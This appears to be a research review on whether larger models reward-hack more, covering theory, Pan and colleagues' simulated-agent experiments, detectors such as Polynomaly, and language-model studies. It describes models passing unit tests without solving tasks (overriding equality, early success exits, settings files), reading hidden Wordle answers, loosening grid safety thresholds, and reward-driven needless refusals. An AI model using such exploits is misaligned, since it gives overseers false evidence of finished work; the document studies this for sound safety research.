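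Adding tools can widen the gaps in evaluation even if the model gets no larger. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that each tool adds at least one new aspect of quality to check, and that some fraction of the pairs of tools add another. If each tool adds one aspect and every pair adds one more, 10 tools create 55 aspects and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who adds five checks per tool then covers 91% of the aspects with 10 tools, but only 10% with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking grows more severe as developers add tools, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

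That conclusion relies too much on how many numbers the score contains, when distortion depends on which errors are in the score. Wang and Huang argue that one score for the whole result couldn't cover all the interactions because a single number measures only one dimension. But the true reward in their own model is also a single number, and an evaluator that reported it accurately would cause no distortion.

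In Wang and Huang's model, a more capable agent is one with more resources, and it achieves a higher true reward as long as it leaves the evaluation system alone. It puts less than the ideal effort into the unchecked aspects of its work, but its effort on all of them still increases as its resources grow. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some threshold the agent begins to use resources to make its work harder to evaluate, and that the true reward may then fall. They give a partial analysis but say they haven't proved it.

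### Large outcome spaces

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a proxy safe for a very capable agent. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so its code still passes. A much less competent agent would struggle to get any change to the software accepted.

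They compare two baselines. The first is the best policy someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is a highly competent agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. In the settings they consider, the second does far worse, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

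The main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.
- The designer fixes the proxy in advance, using no information about the environment beyond what the true reward itself reveals.
- The agent knows the environment and maximises the expected proxy reward exactly.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and they are independent of what the agent is able to bring about.

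To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must then carry at least this much information about the true reward:

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a competent agent could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it tried. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises an unrelated reward. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins with those probabilities of heads.

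The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. The agent in effect goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy has to be accurate for roughly the top million outcomes.

The bound is large only if D is large or p is extremely small. With p at one in a million, V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.01, the bound is 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and his co-authors get a prohibitive figure for the coding agent by assuming that one outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of them. But those terabytes specify one particular outcome. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, identifying a safe one would take about 7 bits. Their pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely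 rare, as well as on each being hard to attain.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other. A relaxed version groups outcomes into cells that share a reward, and the same kind of bound holds for cells. But the cells are still independent of each other, so the theorem doesn't cover a reward model that learns a general rule from one kind of harm and applies it to another.

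A further theorem shows that, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some low level of optimisation pressure will beat the uninformed baseline, provided that the policies tied for best under that baseline can differ in their actual results. Performance can therefore be better at limited capability than at either extreme. "Capability" here means knowing the environment and being free to act on that knowledge. Parameter count is not part of the theorem, so the result applies to larger models only if their size gives them that knowledge and freedom.

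### The analogy with overfitting

Another argument for amplification comes from overfitting. Researchers want a model that labels new images correctly, but they can train it only on images they already have, so they use performance on those images as a proxy for performance on new ones. Both improve at first. Then the model starts to fit quirks of the training images, and its performance on new images can get worse while its training score keeps rising. By analogy, a system that becomes very efficient at raising any proxy will run out of changes that also improve the goal, and will then raise the proxy in ways that damage the goal.

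However, the analogy predicts a more complicated pattern than steady deterioration with model size. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) explains that error on new data often falls as a model grows, rises until the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. Researchers call this *double descent*.

Linear regression with 100 training examples shows why. The inputs in this example are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the labels contain random noise of variance 1. With 50 parameters, the noise adds about 1 to the expected squared error on new data. It adds 98 with 98 parameters, but only 0.11 with 1,000 if training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. A model with about 100 parameters has almost no freedom in how it fits the data, so its weights must take extreme values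 to fit the noise. With 1,000 parameters, many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and the smallest adds little error on new data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls overfitting *catastrophic* when a model fits the data perfectly but predicts wrongly everywhere else, and places catastrophic overfitting at the peak of the double-descent curve.

Reward hacking need not follow the same pattern, with middle-sized models the most dangerous and further growth fixing the problem. Random noise differs from one example to the next, whereas a misspecified proxy makes the same mistake on new examples too. A huge recommender that generalises well enough to predict watch time perfectly for new viewers will still show them quarrels. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out more generally that such a failure can persist even when training has enough data and finds the best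 possible model.

Their example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers contains both kinds of error. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 100,000 situations, and a model gives only a 50% probability to the evasive manoeuvre that a human driver would make. This adds 0.000007 nats to its average loss, so a reduction of 0.001 nats on ordinary roads would more than offset it. A larger model might have the capacity to get both right. But human drivers also roll through stop signs, and a larger model would learn to imitate that more accurately.

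### Why a larger model might have less to gain

Generalisation could still help if larger models tend to learn the intended behaviour. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that adding parameters makes a network more flexible and strengthens its bias towards simple solutions, so that a larger trained model can be compressed into less memory than a smaller one. This bias would make a model less likely to learn exploits made of many special cases, such as a list of expected test outputs. The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of such explanations, points out that these explanations define simplicity for individual models but don't prove that it leads to good generalisation.

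Sometimes the exploit is the simpler solution. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 bits of corrections per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05. The shortcut has the shorter total description until there are 6,000 examples. More data can therefore push a model away from a shortcut, but only if the shortcut makes mistakes on that data. If the proxy itself rewards the shortcut, more examples of the same kind won't have this effect.

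A better argument is that a large pretrained model may begin so close to good behaviour that cheating offers little extra reward. A standard result for training with a KL penalty of strength β makes this precise. At the optimum,

odds of exploit to honest work = starting odds × exp(proxy advantage of the exploit / β)

Suppose the odds of an exploit against honest work start at 1 to 1,000, and β is 0.5. If a small model scores 4 for honest work and 9 for the exploit, the exploit's advantage is 5, and training raises its share to about 96%. If a large model scores 9.5 for honest work and 10 for the exploit, the advantage is 0.5, and the exploit's share stays below 0.3%.

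This protection disappears on tasks that are too hard even for the large model, because cheating again has a large advantage. The starting odds can also change with size, since a larger model may be more likely to produce an exploit before training. The formula describes the optimum, which real training may not reach because it may never sample a rare exploit.

Larger models may also be better at working out what people want from an imperfect instruction. *SpecBench* (2026) offers this as an explanation for why stronger coding agents show smaller hacking gaps. But inferring what a user wants is closely related to inferring what a grader rewards. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models from o3 onwards increasingly reasoned about how they were rewarded, graded or overseen during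 part of their capabilities-focused training. This is evidence about training rather than size, and a model can reason about a grader without exploiting it.

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour which of the two kinds of inference it is making. OpenAI researchers give the example of a model that comes to believe its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and starts using them. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have concluded that the user would like them too. The researchers therefore make the grader's preference conflict with the user's or the developer's, so that the model can't satisfy both.

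Larger models might also pursue exploits less consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varies between attempts (variance). In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. This is weak evidence against amplification, because the questions had known right answers and the study didn't measure proxy exploitation. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

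### When the proxy improves too

All of these arguments are harder to settle when the proxy is a learned reward model, because developers can enlarge it along with the policy. A better reward model has less error, but a more capable policy also lowers the amount of error that is tolerable, so the outcome depends on which of the two falls faster.

In the video example, suppose a reward model now filters out quarrels before the recommender chooses, and each new generation of the reward model halves the share that gets through. When the recommender's reach goes from 9 to 14 minutes, the tolerable share shrinks by a factor of 4.4, a reduction that takes the reward model a little over two generations to match. Going from 14 to 20 minutes shrinks the tolerable share by a factor of about 1,500, which takes nearly eleven generations. These figures depend on the assumed distributions, but they show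 that a rate of improvement in the proxy that is enough at one stage can be far too slow at the next.

A larger reward model also corrects only some errors. It can fit the judges' comparisons more closely and better predict their preferences between new answers, but if the judges consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, it will learn that preference more accurately.

The competing views predict different experimental results:

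| View | Larger policy, same proxy | Larger reward model as well |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimisation separates valued things | Proxy reward rises, and true reward eventually falls with size | Harm appears later, or not at all if the proxy's errors shrink fast enough |
| Overfitting analogy | Harm peaks at a middle size, then recedes | The reward model's own errors also peak at a middle size |
| Larger models generalise and infer intent | Both rewards rise, and exploits become rarer on tasks the model can do | Further improvement, since both models move towards what people want |

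To tell these apart, an experiment must measure the true reward separately and hold the optimisation pressure fixed while the model grows. It must also distinguish a widening gap between the proxy and true rewards from a fall in the true reward. If a small model scores 6 on both, and a large one scores 10 on the proxy and 8 on the true reward, the proxy has become a worse guide but the larger model is still more useful. The choice of tasks also matters, because if honest work can already earn nearly the full proxy score, even a model that is very good at finding exploits gains little by using them.

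## What did the first controlled experiments on agent size find?

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on how a policy's size affects reward hacking and presented them at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained networks of many sizes on each proxy, and scored the trained policies on a true reward they also wrote. Every proxy was a fixed formula, so only the policy's capacity could vary.

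Each agent had two neural networks of equal size, an actor and a critic. The actor chose the actions, and the critic estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The experiments varied the width and depth of both networks, so the largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

### Four environments and nine proxies

In the traffic simulator, the policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. One road layout has an on-ramp joining a highway, and another has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. In the COVID simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy receives test results each day and raises, lowers or maintains the stage of social-distancing rules. In the glucose simulator, it sets an insulin dose every five minutes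 for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and scores points for destroying enemies.

The traffic proxies include all three kinds of flaw described earlier. The proxy with the wrong scope measures velocity only near the merge, so a queue further back doesn't lower the policy's proxy reward.

| Environment | Kind of flaw | What is wrong with the proxy | True reward fell as networks grew? | Sudden shift? |
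|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Velocity replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Velocity counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for illness | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
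| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Shooting penalised | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell as agents got larger in five of the nine cases, and the fall was sudden in four of those five. Summaries usually omit these counts. For example, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites the experiments as evidence that policies become more capable at reward hacking, but this is true of only some of the nine proxies.

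Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to a fall, compared with four of the five that replaced a quantity, left one out or measured it in too small an area. This may be because a misweighted proxy still gives some weight to everything that matters. But nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and giving a quantity a small enough weight can be as bad as leaving it out.

### The highway merge

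The best-known case is the on-ramp task, where the proxy was average velocity. Smaller networks learned to merge the autonomous cars into highway traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp so that they never merged. Average velocity rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. But average commute time got much worse because the people on the ramp were stuck.

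Suppose 18 cars are on a 600-metre stretch of highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, the highway cars travel at 24 metres per second and the ramp cars at 20. If the first ramp car stops instead, it blocks the one behind it, and the highway cars travel at 30.

| | Average velocity | Average journey time after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp cars merge | 23.6 m/s | 25.5 s | 25.5 s |
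| Ramp cars stop | 27 m/s | 48 s | 78 s |

The two measures disagree because a stationary car's velocity can't fall below zero, but its journey time keeps growing. Stopping two cars therefore carries a limited penalty under the proxy and an unlimited one under the true reward. The measures would agree well enough if all the cars were moving at similar speeds.

Even a small network could probably represent the exploit, because "brake on the ramp and stay there" is a simple rule. The larger networks may have been better at finding it during training. If so, a different training method might have led the small networks to the same exploit.

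### Lockdowns and insulin

In the COVID case, the proxy included public health and economic health but not political cost. The larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, before infections had visibly spread, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because restrictions without clear signs of infection may cause public unrest. The larger networks' policy did better on everything the proxy measured, so whether it was worse overall depends on how heavily the true reward weights political cost. A reader who cares less about that cost might prefer the larger networks' policy.

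The glucose case is even more open to dispute. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerous blood-sugar levels, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. The researchers priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall.

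At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A larger network that gave 10 extra units a day would have to prevent at least one visit about every 14 months to cover the cost of the extra insulin. But many patients would pay for a lower risk even if it didn't save them money. For them the larger network did better, and the tally would be four failures out of nine.

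Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the roles, treating health risk as the true reward and giving the policy a proxy that prioritised the cost of insulin. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also treats cost as the proxy. This version is a clearer example of harm, since a policy that saves money by withholding insulin endangers the patient, but its results don't show whether larger networks would do more of this.

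### When larger agents did better

In one Riverraid case, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which Pan and colleagues called a "pacifist" run. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which players normally raise by shooting things. Larger networks shot less but earned a higher true reward, because they flew more skilfully, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints.

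Greater skill helped agents earn both the proxy and true rewards here, much as in the earlier example of a coding model that can solve a hard task honestly. Some agents still exploited the proxy, using a bug that held the plane in place at the start of the level while the game continued. This earned them a high pacifist reward without flying. But larger networks had higher game scores overall, so the exploit was not enough to make scores fall as size increased.

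### Sudden shifts

In four cases, the true reward dropped sharply between one network size and the next, and the policy's behaviour usually changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues called these drops *phase transitions*, by analogy with water freezing. They warned that such shifts make safety hard to monitor, because tests on a series of small models may not reveal a problem that appears in the next one.

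Some of the suddenness probably comes from the environment. A car on the ramp either merges or stays there, which leaves little room for an intermediate policy. Laidlaw and colleagues provide evidence for this from runs with a fixed network size. They trained the traffic policy on average velocity, added a penalty for getting into situations that are rare under human-like driving, and varied the strength of that penalty. The figures below are medians over five random seeds, and a less negative true reward is better.

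| Penalty strength | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |

Doubling the penalty changed the typical outcome from a blocked ramp to a good policy. At the middle setting, the standard deviation is so large that some of the five runs must still have failed badly. A smooth change in the training set-up can therefore cause an abrupt change in the true reward, even when capacity stays the same. Near such a threshold, the policy a run learns can depend on chance, so a sharp drop between two network sizes is convincing only if it recurs across several seeds.

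A shift may also be easier to predict than the term "phase transition" implies. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method that learns from reference runs how reward hacking develops, then predicts when it will begin under other training set-ups. The predictions captured how the onset moved with changes in model size, learning rate, number of sampled attempts or prompt order. This might give developers some warning, but they would first need suitable reference runs, and a method that has learned one exploit may not predict a new one.

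### Other ways to make an agent more capable

Besides model size, Pan and colleagues varied the other three components of what they call optimization power.

- *Training steps.* In Riverraid, they used a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training lowered the true reward.
- *Precision of actions.* In traffic, they rounded each acceleration to a multiple of some fixed amount. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.
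- *Quality of observations.* In the COVID simulator, they tested a larger share of the population, which gave the policy better information about infections. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

In the size comparison, a misweighted Riverraid proxy of this kind caused no harm, but training for longer did cause harm. It is therefore useful to distinguish capacity from optimisation pressure.

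The other two results support the general trend less well than they first appear to. If agents became better at exploiting the proxy, the proxy reward should rise as the true reward falls, but here the true reward fell and the proxy reward barely rose. Several policies may have had nearly the same proxy reward but very different true rewards, so that a small change in the agent's abilities was enough to switch training from one to another. Misspecification would still be the cause, but more because the proxy failed to distinguish good policies from bad ones than because it strongly rewarded bad ones.

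### Positive correlation was no protection

Reward hacking happened even where proxy and true reward were clearly positively correlated, so a designer could not have relied on that correlation to spot a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues measured it across 30 runs of a policy, once very early in training and once when the policy had its highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower in the trained policy than in the early one, but still high. Among the environments they tested, only the highway merge with velocity as the proxy had a negative correlation.

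Even in that case, the sign of the correlation depends on whose driving is measured. It is positive for the human-like driving that Laidlaw and colleagues used as their base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their driving includes almost no cases where the two measures disagree. A designer who checked the proxy against ordinary traffic would have found it reasonable, but the policy trained on it would then have behaved in ways the check did not cover.

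### Detecting the bad policies

If the true reward is unavailable, a developer needs another way to detect that a policy has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues created a benchmark for this, called Polynomaly. They trained policies of various sizes in the traffic and COVID environments. One of the researchers then labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and they left out the ambiguous ones. A detector is given a trusted policy, which is a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable true reward, and must identify the problematic policies without access to the true reward.

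Their own detectors measured how differently the trusted policy and the unknown policy act. At each step, a detector calculated the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, using one of two standard measures (the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance). It then took either the average of these distances over the run or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50%. The detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each scored below 60% on at least one task. On the COVID task, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 45%, while the range of Hellinger distances scored 88%. On the traffic task with the wrong scope, the same two detectors scored 75% and 57%,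 respectively.

Distance from a trusted policy is a poor measure of harm, which helps explain the uneven results. A policy may differ from the trusted one because it is better. Harmful policies also vary in how long they behave unusually. A car that stays on the ramp behaves oddly the whole time, but a government that locks down unusually early may behave normally for most of the epidemic, so an average hides the few days that matter.

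Small differences between policies can also add up over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a glucose policy that administers only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step but drives the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that a penalty on differences in action probabilities can't in general guarantee that a policy is no worse than the base policy. Their proof uses a situation that the policy can leave but never return to. Suppose the base policy leaves with a probability of 1% at each step and the new policy with a probability of 2%. The two choose almost the same actions at any given step, so even if leaving is harmful, a detector that checks one step at a time would find very little wrong. But after 100 steps, the chance of having left is 63% under the base policy and 87% under the new one.

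### Later uses of the environments

Several groups have since used these environments to study how to prevent reward hacking, and their results confirm that the proxies can do serious harm. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the true reward of three policies in each environment: a base policy that imitates ordinary behaviour, a policy trained on the proxy alone, and a policy trained on the true reward. The figures are medians over five seeds.

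| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands, roles reversed) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three cases, training on the proxy left the true reward far below that of the base policy, so they count as reward hacking even under the definition that requires a fall below the starting level. The last column shows that the tasks were not too hard for the networks, which found much better policies when trained on the true reward.

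But these figures don't measure how often a flawed proxy fails, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings partly to make sure that reward hacking would occur, so that they could test ways to prevent it. They also used a single network design for each environment, such as four layers of 512 units for traffic. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, likewise kept the network sizes fixed when they trained policies against the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation. The later work therefore reproduced the hacking but didn't test the effect of size, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the original size comparison.

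### How far the results generalise

The networks were tiny compared with language models. In the later traffic experiments, the connections between the four 512-unit layers amount to about 800,000 parameters, roughly one nine-thousandth as many as in a 7-billion-parameter language model. A trend across small networks may continue, stop or reverse in models that much larger, and the sudden shifts are another reason to distrust extrapolation in either direction.

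The researchers also chose the proxies' flaws. They needed proxies that differed from the true reward in a known way, and a proxy that didn't affect behaviour would have been uninteresting. Five failures out of nine is therefore evidence that larger policies can do worse under plausible proxies, but not that 56% of proxies in general would fail. The count also depends on what one takes the true reward to be, as the COVID and glucose cases show.

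The most important difference from current systems is that these agents learned each task only from its reward. They had no prior knowledge of why people build on-ramps or what a commuter wants, so a larger network was no better able to work out what the designer meant. The experiments support the view that stronger optimisation improves some things people value without improving others, but they can't test whether larger pretrained models are better at inferring intentions. Experiments with language models can test this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters reached similar proxy rewards from a weak AI judge, and the larger ones earned higher scores from a panel of stronger judges.

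## Do larger language models exploit automatic checks more often?

In many language model training tasks, the proxy reward is a program. A unit test runs the model's code and compares the output with the expected one. A format rule checks for required parts of an answer, and an answer matcher compares the final answer with a stored one. Developers can easily run such checks millions of times, but each check covers only a few features of the work.

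### Passing a check without doing the task

Suppose a test for a sorting program gives it the list 3, 1, 2 and passes if the result equals 1, 2, 3. Python lets whoever writes the program define what "equals" means for the object it returns, so they can make that object equal to everything. A program that returns such an object passes every test of this kind without sorting anything. Other programs end the test run early with a code that signals success, or add a settings file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes the reported results.

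Answer matchers have similar gaps. *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* describes a task in which a model sees a few labelled plants and must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "plants with purple leaves are toxic". A model can instead list the labels it saw, such as "plant 1 is toxic, plant 2 is safe". The list passes a simple check because it is correct for every plant in the example. The testers catch this trick by renaming the plants and checking again, since a real rule still works under new names.

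A rule that checks only an answer's format is even weaker. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded it only for format. The reward grew 4.7-fold, while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

Such exploits are common outside purpose-built experiments. Shetty and Jain (2025) examined attempts at GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make existing code run faster. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were hacks, such as storing the results of earlier calls or deleting features to fake a speed-up. In 18% of attempts, the model's exploit also passed the benchmark's correctness tests.

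A model can know what people want and cheat anyway, so the hope in Section 3 that larger models will infer this is only part of the answer. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes models exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. When asked, the same models showed that they knew users didn't want this.

### Image questions at four model sizes

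Yao and colleagues also compared four sizes of one model family, Qwen3-VL, which takes both images and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The researchers first trained each model to imitate reference answers to 2,439 questions, which produced a baseline model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 649 questions (415 harmless and 234 risky).

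The simplest reward, called outcome-only, gives 3 points for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it. For a harmless question, it gives 1.5 for answering and −1.5 for refusing. It detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", and it doesn't check whether answers are correct.

With these numbers, refusing scores better on average whenever the model thinks a question has more than a one-in-three chance of being risky. About 36% of the training questions were risky, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would average 0.12 points by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything. A model that could always tell them apart would average 2.04. Training on this reward therefore pushes a weak model towards needless refusals, but a strong model scores better if it answers harmless questions.

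The results fit this pattern. A judge labelled answers to 320 clear-cut test questions as reward hacking when, for example, the model refused needlessly or gave a generic reply. The table shows the share of answers labelled this way. The second reward adds points for words shared with a reference answer. The third also adds points for naming things in the image, and subtracts points for words in neither the reference answer nor the list of things in the image.

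| Parameters | Outcome-only reward | Plus reference words | Plus image words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under all three rewards. Under the outcome-only reward, though, nearly all of the improvement had occurred by 8 billion parameters. Quadrupling that size changed the label on only two or three of 320 answers.

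Training on the outcome-only reward still harmed the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. The judge scored 54.9% of its answers below those it had given before reinforcement learning, and the average score fell by 0.64 on a scale of 0 to 10. Many answers therefore got worse without counting as hacks. Because each model was compared with its own earlier version, these results don't show that the largest model was worse than the smallest.

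One reason may be that the reward favours short answers. It subtracts 0.01 points per word and adds 0.1 points for any answer longer than five words, so a six-word answer to a harmless question scores 1.54 points, while a careful 100-word answer scores 0.60. A larger model may be better at recognising which questions to answer, but answering them well does not increase its reward.

Adding reference words to the reward helped more than increasing model size beyond 8 billion parameters. With that reward, the largest model's average score rose by 0.22 over its baseline, although 26.4% of its answers still got worse. The extra check for image words made results worse at every size, probably because a model can mention an object in the picture, such as a knife, without using it to answer the question.

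All of these figures depend on the judgments of Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger model from the same family, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may affect the rates. The judge also saw a reference answer for each question, written by the same model that wrote the baseline models' training answers, so it may have preferred the baselines partly for their style. That would inflate the 54.9%, but it wouldn't obviously explain why hacking fell with size.

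A separate stress test suggests that larger models hack less only when the reward favours honest work. Its reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for an ordinary answer, whatever the question, so models gained nothing by being better at recognising harmless questions. With one training algorithm (GRPO), the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% across model sizes, and with another (RLOO) it stayed at 67% to 68%. With a third (DAPO), however, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. The effect of size thus depended on the training method as well as the reward.

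### Coding problems at three model sizes

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found the opposite trend. They trained Qwen2.5 coding models on competitive programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite vulnerable to the three Python tricks described above. A complete suite stood in for the true reward. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the proxy and less than 10% on the complete suite.

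| Parameters | Hacking rate after training | Could explain the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

The last column measures whether a model understood its grader. The researchers showed each model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass despite failing the task. The column gives the share of programs for which two AI judges rated all three answers highly.

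In the 14-billion-parameter model, this understanding came before the cheating. The model began to assess correctness at around training step 27, to predict the grader's verdict at step 47 and to describe exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164. Its score on the complete tests rose to 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its proxy score rose to 0.86.

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the understanding contributed to the hacking. They identified and removed directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities. The hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, and the model's ability to write code without a grader barely changed. But ordinary failures became more common, so removing the directions stopped some cheating but didn't lead the model to solve those problems honestly.

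The evidence for a size threshold is weaker because it comes from only three models, all given the same amount of training. Even the 14-billion-parameter model took 164 steps to start hacking steadily, so the smallest might have started with more training. The models may also differ in earlier training as well as size. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 62% matches the paper's score for a version without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), while the main 14-billion-parameter model had been instruction-tuned. The paper lists a 32-billion-parameter model in its set-up but reports no size result for it.

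How well a model understands the grader also doesn't determine how often it cheats. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score for understanding, 82%, but a hacking rate of 48%. When the researchers switched a hacking model to the true reward, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, while its understanding stayed almost the same. After they restored the flawed proxy, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so a model with a low hacking rate can still be readily able to hack.

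### Hard tasks and easy exploits

The two experiments may disagree because larger models improved at different things in each. Even a 2-billion-parameter model can refuse a question, so in the image experiment larger models mainly got better at the honest alternative. The Python tricks take some knowledge of how tests work, so larger models found them more easily. But the programming problems remained hard even for the largest model, and honest attempts still often failed. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so this explanation needs separate evidence.

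In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied task difficulty and exploit difficulty separately. They gave models text games and access to a set of files, and planted ways to cheat. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for instance, one file contained the secret word, and a bug filled out any guess of fewer than five letters with letters from the secret word. Software recorded each use of these exploits, so no judge had to interpret the model's behaviour.

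To make the games harder, the researchers cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Across most of the five models and three games, hacking became more common as the games got harder. Hacking became rarer when the researchers hid the Wordle solution deeper among other files and then encrypted it. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, always read the solution when the prompt told them where it was, but never did when they had to look for it.

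Many games are easier for a more capable model, which should reduce hacking, but many exploits are easier too, which should increase it. A benchmark can show either trend, depending on how hard its tasks and exploits are for the models it compares.

Roth and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and the presumably smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The two models' average rates across four types of hack were similar, at 8.5% and 10.0% respectively. GPT-5.4-mini exploited bugs in the game code more often (40% of runs against 28%), but that is a difference of three runs out of 25. GPT-5.4 occasionally read or altered its opponent's instructions, which GPT-5.4-mini never did.

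Some of the exploits that Roth and colleagues counted are debatable. The standard prompt told models that they had access to the files and didn't forbid reading any of them, so a model might open a solution file out of curiosity. Repeated exploits are harder to excuse. In runs of ten Wordle games with continuous memory, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate of hacking but didn't eliminate it.

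### Visible and held-out tests

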